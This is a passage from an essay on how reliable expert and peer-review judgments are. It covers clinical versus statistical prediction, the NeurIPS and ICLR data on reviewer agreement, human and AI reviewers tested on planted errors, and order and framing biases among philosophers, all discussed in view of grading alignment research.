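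More confident clinicians are slightly more accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy across 36 studies and 1,485 clinicians. If both follow a normal distribution, the more confident of two clinicians is the more accurate one about 55 percent of the time. Miller and colleagues say the field had assumed a weaker relationship. Confidence was least informative when clinicians made repeated judgments, as people do when they grade a stack of papers.

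### Broken legs

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would set the formula aside. Broken legs are too rare for a study of cinema habits to include as a cue, but a human sees at once that this one is decisive.

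In research, too, a single fact can justify overriding a formula. For example, a paper may report an excellent benchmark score, and a reviewer may discover that the test questions were in the model's training data. The reviewer should then reject the result, however many points the paper earns for novelty, clarity and experimental design.

But people also see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 70 percent right, and an expert overrides 100 of them. In 10 of these cases, the expert has spotted a real broken leg and corrects an error. The other 90 are ordinary cases, in which the formula was right 63 times and wrong 27 times. The overrides therefore correct 37 errors and introduce 63, so accuracy falls to about 67 percent. Overriding such a formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert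 picks out.

Experts' record suggests that they override formulas too readily. In many of Kuncel and colleagues' studies, the experts had information that the formula left out, including anything unusual about the applicant, and still predicted less accurately. The objection remains sound for facts that are both decisive and easy to check. It applies to contaminated test data, since a second reviewer can look for the same questions in the training set, but not to a feeling that a project lacks promise.

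### Whether the comparisons were fair

A comparison would be unfair if the formula used facts the expert never saw. Kuncel and colleagues excluded such comparisons, with one partial exception where they could not be sure. They also excluded formulas whose designers chose the cues after seeing which ones worked.

Experts can more fairly object that most of the tasks in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection used written profiles, which leave out much of what an experienced clinician might notice in a meeting. This limits what those studies can show about experts at work. It matters less for people who grade research, since they normally judge from written documents.

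Selection may also have exaggerated the formulas' advantage in some studies. In Dawes's example, faculty could rate only admitted students. If admission depended on the committee's ratings, all these students had fairly high committee ratings, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. The range of grades and test scores would have shrunk less. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for selection, but expected a correction to increase the formulas' advantage. That is plausible if selection narrowed the range of the experts' ratings and the formulas' scores equally, but not if selection was based on the experts' ratings.

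Experts and formulas perform more similarly in medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covered 31 studies and concluded that rules and clinicians probably differed because they used different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A doctor who orders a scan at a 5 percent risk will miss fewer cases than a rule that requires 10 percent, but will raise more false alarms. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms do. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects more papers than a colleague may be just as good at telling good papers from bad.

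### The defence of clinical judgment

Some defenders of clinical judgment argue that medicine depends on implicit knowledge, which doctors can acquire only through years of practice. They also argue that doctors must decide about individual patients, not averages, but a doctor's expectations about one patient come from earlier patients, as a formula's predictions do. Finally, they point out that simple rules of thumb sometimes match elaborate statistical models. But a doctor who strictly follows a rule of thumb is applying a formula, so this supports short formulas more than discretion.

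Implicit knowledge doesn't seem to greatly improve the way experts combine facts. If it did, C should be well above zero and experience should help more than it does. Implicit knowledge may be more useful earlier, when experts identify the facts to be combined. Somebody has to recognise the abnormal cells on a biopsy slide before any formula can count them, and somebody has to recognise a weak control condition in an experiment before a formula can take it into account. Scoring rubrics, in which reviewers rate the parts and a fixed rule adds up the ratings, are meant to use the strengths of both experts and formulas.

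Another defence of expert judgment is that people can adapt when circumstances change and formulas can't. Kuncel and colleagues answer that what makes a good manager has changed little over decades, and that a formula keeps working unless a good sign becomes a bad one, which they say nobody has observed. This is reassuring about using formulas to hire managers, but it is little evidence about AI research, where methods change within months. For example, polished writing may once have been a weak sign of careful work because it took effort, but it may no longer be one now that a language model can polish any proposal.

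### Grading without a criterion

Researchers could make all these comparisons because they had outcomes to check the predictions against. Often the outcome was another opinion, such as a supervisor's rating of a worker or a professor's rating of a student. A similar formula could predict what experts will think of a research project in five years. It might work well, but it would reproduce any error those experts share.

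When experiments settle which of two ideas worked, researchers can test human experts and language models against the result. Most grading of alignment research has no such result. A researcher with a reviewer's past scores and the cues behind them can still estimate the reviewer's policy and its consistency, Rs, but not G, Re or C, which all depend on outcomes. The table shows why this matters, using the example of a reviewer with an Rs of 0.8 in a field where Re is 0.7 and C is 0.

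| Reviewer's knowledge (G) | Accuracy of the reviewer | Accuracy of a formula copying the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| −0.3 | −0.17 | −0.21 |

The formula is perfectly consistent in every row. It is a clear improvement in the first, barely matters in the second, and makes a harmful policy worse in the third. The reviewer's scores could look identical in all three cases, so nobody could tell from the scores which row applied.

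Consistency still has some value of its own. Two equally good proposals should not get different grades because a reviewer was tired, and a formula prevents that. It also puts the weights in writing, so other people can object to them. A funder could avoid choosing weights by making them all equal, but someone would still have to decide whether each cue counts for or against a proposal. In alignment research, experts can disagree about exactly that, as the split over the jailbreak proposals suggests.

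## How often reviewers of the same paper agree

A reviewer can apply the same policy to every paper and still disagree with all their colleagues. Measuring how much a grade depends on the reviewer requires several people to judge the same paper. Journals produce such data because they commonly send a manuscript to two or more reviewers.

### Journals

Domenic Cicchetti surveyed the early studies in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1991). He found low agreement across disciplines, although referees of grant proposals agreed more about which proposals lacked merit than about which had it.

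*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts. In studies that reported kappa, the average was 0.17, which means reviewers achieved about a sixth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

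The true figures are probably lower. Small studies reported more agreement than large ones, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that a small study is hard to publish unless it finds high agreement. Average agreement is 0.23 when large studies get more weight. Studies that didn't describe their rating scale also reported more agreement, which is another reason to distrust the high figures.

The meta-analysis did not find that reviewers agreed more in the natural sciences than in the social sciences, or that they agreed more when they didn't know who wrote the paper. It could easily have missed a modest difference, because only seven of its results came from the natural sciences and only three from journals that hid authors' names.

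An intraclass correlation of 0.34 limits the validity of one review to √0.34, or about 0.58. The validity of the average of two reviews is at most 0.71.

### The NeurIPS experiments

Agreement between two reviewers doesn't show how often a decision would change with different reviewers, because an editor or committee combines several reviews. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice measured how often decisions change. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, and 166 completed the process. They look back on the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

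Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021, with 882 papers. Each committee had its own reviewers and area chair, who led the discussion and recommended a decision. Authors replied to each committee separately, and the committees didn't know anyone else was judging the same paper.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
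|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that got different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Different decisions expected from a lottery | 39% | 35% |
| Accept precision | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Accept precision expected from a lottery | 26% | 23% |

Accept precision is the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other also accepts. In 2021 the committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, with 99 in common, so accept precision pooled across both committees was 198/401, or 49.4 percent. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that the 2014 and 2021 experiments are easy to confuse, because 50.6 percent was the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted in 2014 and the share that it rejected in 2021.

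If both committees had accepted 22.7 percent of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 of the papers, or about 35 percent. The real committees disagreed on 23 percent, about a third less. This proportional reduction is kappa, here about 0.34. It is twice the journal average, as one would hope, since this kappa is for whole committees and not single reviewers.

Because most submissions are rejected, two committees can agree on most papers but on only half of those they accept. Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25 percent of papers, and Lawrence predicted 20 percent. Both were close, but many researchers were still surprised that half the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. That estimate of one half is imprecise because each committee accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the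 plausible range for accept precision, the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept, at roughly 38 to 64 percent.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists, while two random lists of those lengths would share about one.

After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their supervisors what the other committee had written. They received comments on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48 percent of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 percent, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent preferred the other committee's. Some committees had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other committee missed. For 24 papers,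 both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so even a unanimous committee can be a poor guide to another's decision.

Some authors put more effort into answering the committee that had given them higher scores, which probably raised the disagreement rate. But the experiment also counted 118 of the 882 papers as agreement because their authors withdrew them after seeing reviews, and this lowered the rate. Among the remaining papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6 percent.

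### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with how often other work later cited those papers, using the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

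Part of that contrast arises because accepted papers, like the admitted students in Dawes's example, have a narrow range of scores, which lowers the correlation. If scores are normally distributed and relate to citations in the same way throughout, a correlation of 0.22 in the bottom three quarters implies about 0.15 in the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors lower, which is limited evidence that reviewers have particular trouble ranking good papers.

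Reviewers had also predicted whether each paper would have a major impact, and these predictions correlated with citations slightly better than their scores did, at 0.16. Their stated confidence had the highest correlation, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. If so, scores could predict citations partly because reviewers reward presentation. Citations measure influence, which a paper can have even if it is wrong.

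### Five years of ratings at ICLR

Duplicating reviews for the 2021 experiment added about a tenth to the committee's workload. ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, publishes the ratings of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers can study agreement there without duplicating reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) analysed the first-round ratings from 2023 to 2027, before discussion had much chance to affect them.

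Their model gives each paper a quality s, drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. A reviewer's reading of the paper is

x = s + e

where e is a random error with variance v, drawn afresh for every review. The review form turns x into one of a few possible ratings. Two readings of the same paper then have a correlation of 1/(1 + v). Arbuzov and colleagues estimated v for each year from the mix of ratings that papers received. It rose from 2.73 to 4.21, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

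They then simulated a conference using each year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews. The conference accepted the 32 percent of papers with the highest average ratings, and a paper deserved acceptance if it was among the top 32 percent by quality.

| Year | Correlation between two readings | Papers | Top-tenth papers rejected | Accepted papers that belong | Accepted papers that fresh reviewers would accept |
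|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.27 | 4,833 | 13% | 67.5% | 56.4% |
| 2024 | 0.23 | 6,954 | 15% | 65.7% | 54.3% |
| 2025 | 0.22 | 11,423 | 16% | 64.8% | 53.6% |
| 2026 | 0.20 | 18,791 | 17% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
| 2027 | 0.19 | 40,458 | 25% | 58.5% | 47.0% |

Choosing papers at random would give 32 percent in both columns about accepted papers, so the reviews still help. But "quality" in this model means whatever reviewers' judgments have in common, including shared taste, so the table shows only how well a few reviewers approximate the judgment of many.

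The obvious explanation for the fall is that overworked reviewers became careless. If so, ratings of the same paper should have spread further apart, but between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, their variance fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell much more, from 0.73 to 0.49. Putting these figures into the formula for the intraclass correlation gives 0.73/3.00, or 0.24, in 2023 and 0.49/2.54, or 0.19, in 2025. (Both are a little below the table's correlations because they use the ratings as recorded on the form.)

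Papers had bunched together near the cutoff. On ICLR's scale in those years, a 5 meant just below the acceptance threshold, a 6 meant just above it, and an 8 meant a clear accept. The share of 8s fell from 12.0 to 7.8 percent, and by 2025 about six ratings in ten were a 5 or a 6. Ordinary disagreement between reviewers could then decide the outcome for many more papers. It isn't clear from the ratings whether more submissions were middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8. The share of low ratings hardly changed, which is weak evidence that reviewers had not become harsher in general.

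Extra noise explains only 0.7 points of the large drop in 2027, when the share of papers that belong fell by 5.4 points. The rest came from a cut in reviews per paper, from 3.9 to 3.1, and a switch from six rating levels to four. Three ratings on a four-point scale have few possible averages, so 21 percent of the simulated papers tied exactly at the cutoff, and the simulation chose among them at random. Real area chairs couldn't use average scores to separate tied papers either, but they can read the reviews. The 2027 ratings come from a snapshot on 6 November 2026, so later reviews may have reversed some of the drop.

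More reviewing would help only a little. Returning to 3.9 reviews per paper would raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5 to 60.8 percent. It would take about 33,000 more reviews, or about fifty working years at three hours per review. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this kind of diminishing return.

Arbuzov and colleagues prefer to collect many quick judgments first. After an automated check, twenty people who had submitted other papers would each rank a short summary of the paper against others, and only the leading papers would get full reviews. In their simulation, this finds 76 percent of the papers in the top quarter, compared with 57 percent when each paper gets three full reviews. The result depends on the untested assumption that these people, reading only a summary, judge a paper about as well as reviewers who read all of it.

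### What discussion does to agreement

After the first round at ICLR, authors reply and reviewers can change their ratings. Among the 2025 papers that reached a decision, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Reviewers raised 30 percent of their ratings and lowered 1.5 percent. They raised about half of the ratings that were far below the same paper's other ratings and about a third of those level with them, but lowered only one in twenty of those far above.

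When reviewers change their scores just to fit in with the others, agreement increases but selection can get worse. Suppose one paper gets three 6s, while another gets an 8, a 6 and a 3. The first has the higher average, 6.0 to 5.7. If the reviewer who gave the 3 raises it to 6 to match the others, the second paper moves ahead with an average of 6.7. Nobody has learned anything new about that paper, but its average no longer includes the evidence from the low score and still includes the evidence from the high one.

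Arbuzov and colleagues tested how much this could matter by simulating papers of known quality and giving them first-round ratings. They then changed each rating as a real reviewer had changed a rating that started at the same level and about as far from the other reviewers' ratings. These changes contained no new information about the simulated papers. With the 2025 data, the correlation between reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that deserved selection fell from 61.3 to 57.7 percent. About a third of the newly selected papers deserved selection, compared with half of those they displaced.

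Real discussion may do better, because an author's reply can correct a reviewer's mistake. Agreement rose more than it did in the simulation, and some of the difference may be because reviewers learned something. Reviewers may also have adjusted their scores to fit a decision they expected.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment is a more direct test, because two committees should agree more as both learn more about a paper. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Authors' uneven replies may have hidden some improvement, but there is little sign that discussion brought the committees closer to agreement.

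The 2014 data support the same conclusion. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general harshness, and a remainder. After they removed harshness, the shared part accounted for half the variance, so two reviews should correlate at 0.50. The average scores of two three-reviewer committees should then correlate at about 0.75, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a correlation of only about 0.29 between single reviews. Reviewers on the same committee apparently agreed more than reviewers on different ones, perhaps because they had talked. A conference that measures agreement after discussion can therefore easily overestimate how reproducible its scores are.

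### Whether reviewing has declined

Most measurements don't show a general decline in the quality of machine learning review as conferences have grown, although many researchers believe it has become worse. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that NeurIPS decisions were less consistent in 2021 than in 2014, although annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. Huang studied final scores at ICLR from 2017 to 2025 with a model much like the one above. Differences between papers accounted for 38 to 58 percent of the variation, depending on the year, with no significant trend.

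The results don't conflict, because Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend in final scores. Agreement fell only in the first round. Reviewers changed 19 percent of ratings on decided papers in 2023 and 31 percent in 2025, and these changes may have restored the lost agreement. Huang used final scores to predict the outcome of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with four reviewers per committee. The model predicted disagreement on 21.9 percent of decided papers, but the actual figure was 26.6 percent. The gap would be expected if final scores make reviewers look more consistent than they are, though random variation in area chairs' decisions could also explain it.

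The text of reviews hasn't obviously deteriorated either. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 1,000 reviews per year from each of three venues for *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* They measured how much each review contained, whether authors could act on it, and whether it referred to specific parts of the paper. The typical review showed no consistent decline, and neither did the worst tenth. Their combined measure correlated at 0.5 to 0.8 with human ratings of review quality. But a long, specific review can still be mistaken, and they didn't measure whether reviewers agreed.

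Acceptance could become less informative even if reviewers are as careful as ever, because more papers are close to the acceptance threshold. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that the growth of conferences also adds to pessimism about peer review, because even if the share of bad reviews stays the same, more people receive one and complain.

### Disagreement as information

Some researchers defend disagreement among reviewers. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who thought too much agreement meant an editor had chosen redundant reviewers, and Liv Langfeldt, who argues that a panel may disagree because it represents many views of what makes research valuable.

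Low agreement between reviewers doesn't mathematically imply that their average score is inaccurate. Suppose a paper's merit depends equally on whether its proof is correct and whether its method is useful, and that these are unrelated. If a theorist grades only the proof and an engineer grades only the usefulness, both perfectly, their scores will have zero correlation, but the average will be exactly right. The rule that validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability doesn't apply here, because it assumes the judges are interchangeable.

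If conferences worked this way, though, two committees that each had a theorist and an engineer would agree with each other, even while their members disagreed. The NeurIPS committees agreed on only half of the papers they accepted. This doesn't refute the defence, because the 2021 organisers split each paper's reviewers between the committees at random, so one committee could have had two theorists and the other none. But then the decision would depend on which experts a paper happened to get, and would be noisy even if every review were insightful.

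Written comments help to separate insight from error, and they show that reviewers notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, broke the 2021 reviews into individual claims. They found that 81 percent of the issues appeared in only one reviewer's comments, and that only about a third of one committee's claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews. A single reviewer raised roughly 6 percent of the issues that a large pool of similar reviewers would eventually find.

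Liu and colleagues used a language model to check the reviewers' concrete criticisms against the papers, and it classified 18 percent as clearly refuted by the text. That figure may be too high, because they used the final versions, in which authors could have fixed real problems. But a criticism that passes the check may still be too trivial to affect a decision. The comments partly support the defence, but they don't show how much of the disagreement in scores comes from valid points.

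Several tests would help to tell different perspectives from noise.

| Test | Result if reviewers see different things | Result if disagreement is noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with the same expertise score the same aspect of a paper | They mostly agree | They still disagree |
| Two committees with the same mix of expertise judge the paper | The committees agree more than their members do individually | The committees agree only as much as averaging would predict |
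| Someone checks the points that only one reviewer raised | Most are correct and important | Many are wrong or trivial |
| The same person grades the paper again after forgetting the first score | The score is about the same | The score changes |

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on the first test. It found that grant reviewers' similarity, expertise and other characteristics mostly had small effects on agreement. Conferences could collect better evidence by asking for separate scores for rigour, clarity, originality and significance, as Cortes and Lawrence recommend. If reviewers agreed on each of these but not on the overall score, they would be weighing the same facts differently, and a programme committee could set the weights in advance.

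Even reviewers who pass all four tests could share a mistaken idea of what makes research good. To show that their varied perspectives make grades more accurate, someone would have to test whether mixed panels predict a later outcome better than like-minded ones.

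## Experiments with planted errors, altered manuscripts and reordered arguments

An experimenter who puts a mistake into a paper can count how many reviewers find it, which provides a standard of correctness that studies of agreement lack. An experimenter can also alter something that should make no difference, such as the author's name, and see whether the grades change. This can expose a bias even when nobody knows the right grade.

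### Human reviewers and planted errors

The medical journal *BMJ* ran the best-known tests on its own reviewers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper already accepted for publication and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses the reviewers found.

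Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test, with nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. Reviewers most often mentioned biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who didn't.

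Several reviewers would find more errors than one. If each had a 0.29 chance of finding any given error, three working independently would together find about 64 percent of the errors (1 − 0.71³). The real figure would be lower, because reviewers tend to find the same, easier errors. The error counts may also understate what reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may not bother to list the rest.

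Schroter's team had randomly assigned the reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. Soon afterwards, the two trained groups found about three major errors and the untrained group about two, but six months later the difference had disappeared. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled this trial with three others that tested training, mentoring or feedback from editors. It found no effect on the quality of reviews, although the trials' results varied a lot and the estimate was imprecise. The feedback in those trials was an editor's rating of the review, which is another opinion, and reviewers can't learn from it which errors they missed.

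### AI reviewers and planted errors

Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers. Language models found seven of them, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test in which AI models inserted errors that invalidate a paper's central claims. Across 713 cases, the best of five models, GPT-5, 39 percent of the time listed the faulty passage among the ten it considered most likely to contain the error.

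Scores in 2026 were often much higher. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The best system, which read each paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary, caught 72 percent of the errors. It caught 85 percent of flaws in experimental design or analysis, but only 47 percent of small changes to equations, such as a flipped sign.

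For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71. Different systems missed different errors, so together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would have asked whether any had gone unreported, but no system did.

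These scores depend heavily on which errors the experimenter chooses. AI models found the errors in Litvak's first set so easily that he replaced them with subtler ones. Scores also depend on what counts as finding an error. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one logical error each, and gave credit only if the finished review listed the error as a weakness. The best system scored 27 percent. Some of the errors counted as missed were in that system's notes but not in its review.

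The AI reviewer that the AAAI conference used on all 22,977 papers in its full review for 2026 also missed some planted flaws. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) tested it on 783 of them, and it caught 64 percent. It did best on flaws in technical correctness, catching 76 percent, and worst on flaws in a paper's significance, catching 45 percent. The stage that checked significance had caught 53 percent of those flaws, so the system lost some when it compiled its final review.

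| Test | Reviewer | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | People | 8 in one paper | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | People | 9 major ones in each of three papers | 29–33% |
| Xi and colleagues | Best AI model, with ten guesses | 713, one at a time | 39% |
| *ProReviewer* | Best AI system | 115, one per paper | 27% |
| Biswas and colleagues | AAAI's AI system | 783, one at a time | 64% |
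| Nguyen and colleagues | Best AI system | Four types, in 24 papers | 72% |
| Litvak | Best AI system | 100 in ten papers | 71% |

The table doesn't show whether AI systems now find more errors than people do. The *BMJ* reviewers read different papers with different errors and were writing ordinary reviews. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same papers and the same instructions.

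It would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch every planted error and still be useless. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems in the original papers, but nobody checked. When Nguyen and colleagues opened their system to the public, users who voted on its comments liked 407 and disliked 283. An AI model classified 39 percent of the disliked comments as false alarms and another 17 percent as trivial.

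### What planted errors leave out

Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the mistakes researchers make. In several of the recent tests, AI models also wrote the errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that such errors may be easy for AI reviewers to notice. They checked 40 of theirs by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. This suggests that most of their planted errors are real, but it doesn't show whether they are typical of researchers' mistakes.

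The more serious problem for grading research is that experimenters can plant only what someone already knows to be wrong. They can easily reverse a correct sign in an equation. But to plant an unpromising research direction, they would need to know which directions are unpromising, and that is what the graders are trying to find out. Someone could be excellent at catching faulty statistics and still be unable to judge whether a study was worth running.

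Results from AI reviewers give some reason to think that finding technical errors and judging novelty and significance are separate skills. Participants at AAAI rated AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors, but their most common complaint was that the AI misjudged novelty and significance. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on 70 machine learning papers and found that people wrote 39 percent of all comments but 80 percent of those about novelty and other issues affecting the whole paper. These counts don't show whether people were right about those issues, and experiments with planted errors can't show it either.

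### Changing the results or the author's name

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers versions of one manuscript about how rewards affect people's interest in an activity. The reviewers worked for a journal of behaviour modification, a field that relies on rewards, so Mahoney could guess which results they would welcome. They rated the same methods lower when the results went against their presumed view. The manuscript also contained a small, unintended mistake. About 71 percent of reviewers noticed it when the results were unwelcome, compared with 25 percent when they were welcome. These percentages are rough because only about fifteen reviewers read each version.

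Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested a similar idea on more reviewers, using an invented trial of antibiotics in surgery. In one version the treatment worked, and in the other it made no difference. Of the reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, 97 percent recommended publishing the positive version and 80 percent recommended publishing the other. That gap might be defensible, since a treatment that works may interest readers more, but reviewers also gave higher scores to the positive version's methods section, which was word for word the same in both. They also found fewer of the planted errors in the positive version, an average of 0.41 compared with 0.85, apparently because reviewers check a paper less carefully when they like its result.

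An author's name can have a larger effect. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 people to review it. The comparison below covers only those whose invitation named no author, so the name couldn't influence who agreed to review.

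| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name thought more highly even of the paper's organisation and figures, which they could judge for themselves. That is harder to defend than treating a laureate's name as evidence of things that are difficult to check, such as whether the data are sound. The 110 reviewers who saw no name still split almost evenly over whether to reject the paper, which is unusually clear evidence of noise. The experiment didn't establish how good the paper was, so we can't tell from it which group came closest to the right verdict.

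This result comes from one paper with an extreme contrast between names, and weaker signs of status seem to matter less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts, varied the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence of bias. But *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to favour famous authors, top universities and top companies. In Godlee's trial, however, reviewers who knew the authors' identities recommended rejection more often than those who didn't.

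### Order and framing effects in philosophers

Conceptual alignment research has to be judged by its arguments, and philosophers have the most training in judging arguments of that kind. They often test a theory against an imagined case. In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, someone must push a bystander into its path to save the five. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people read such cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

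In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used famous cases that most philosophers would recognise, which gave expertise a better chance of reducing the effect of order. Across both groups, 24 percent rated pushing the bystander and diverting the vehicle as morally equal when the diversion came first, compared with 45 percent when the push came first. The shift was at least as large among philosophers as among the others.

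They also tested framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 for certain, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when the options described people saved, and 79 percent when they described deaths. For non-philosophers, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

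Results like these set an upper limit on accuracy even though nobody knows the right answer. If either programme is better, it is better under both descriptions, so at most about 56 percent of the philosophers chose correctly, assuming equal numbers read each description. If the programmes are equally good, nobody was wrong, but the wording still determined the answer for at least 47 percent.

The researchers made half the participants wait before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording swayed them just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or had held stable opinions about them beforehand, did no better. A minute or two of reflection in a survey is much less than a philosopher would give to a paper.

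One objection is that the participants were reasoning well about ambiguous sentences. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would make programme A look better than it does when the text says that 600 will die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect on answers to the second scenario people read, but those answers moved closer to an even split.

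### The dispute over philosophical expertise

Before these studies, most experiments of this kind had used students or other laypeople. Many philosophers replied with what became known as the expertise defence, that only the judgments of trained philosophers matter, just as physicists needn't worry about laypeople's intuitions about physics. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, objected that this defence assumes philosophical training protects people from such mistakes, which nobody had shown. They considered whether philosophers might have better concepts, better theories or more practice with imagined cases, and found no good reason to think any of these would protect them.

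Part of the argument in Horvath (2022), *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, concerns feedback, which Shanteau associated with competent experts. The paper compares philosophy with chess. Chess players judge thousands of positions and promptly learn from stronger players or computers whether they were right. As a result, they differ so much in skill that an international master loses to an average club player less than 1 percent of the time. Philosophers have no independent way to check a verdict about an imagined case, and they don't treat some of their colleagues as masters. When students disagree with a leading philosopher about a case, the philosopher will usually treat the disagreement as a problem rather than expect them to defer.

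Defenders of philosophical expertise doubt that lessons from chess carry over to philosophy. Timothy Williamson, for example, argues that philosophical training includes some of the practice that builds skill elsewhere. Teachers correct students' judgments about cases, and other students challenge those judgments. This can teach students to notice details they had overlooked, but it can also pass on a shared mistake, as medical training once did with bloodletting.

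Horvath distinguishes two claims that defenders might make. The stronger is that philosophers judge cases far better than other people. In the studies he reviews, philosophers' verdicts are mostly similar to laypeople's. In one study, 84 percent of philosophers of language and 77 percent of laypeople gave the same answer to a well-known puzzle about names. He takes this as evidence against the stronger claim, but the verdicts would also be similar if the cases were easy and both groups were mostly right.

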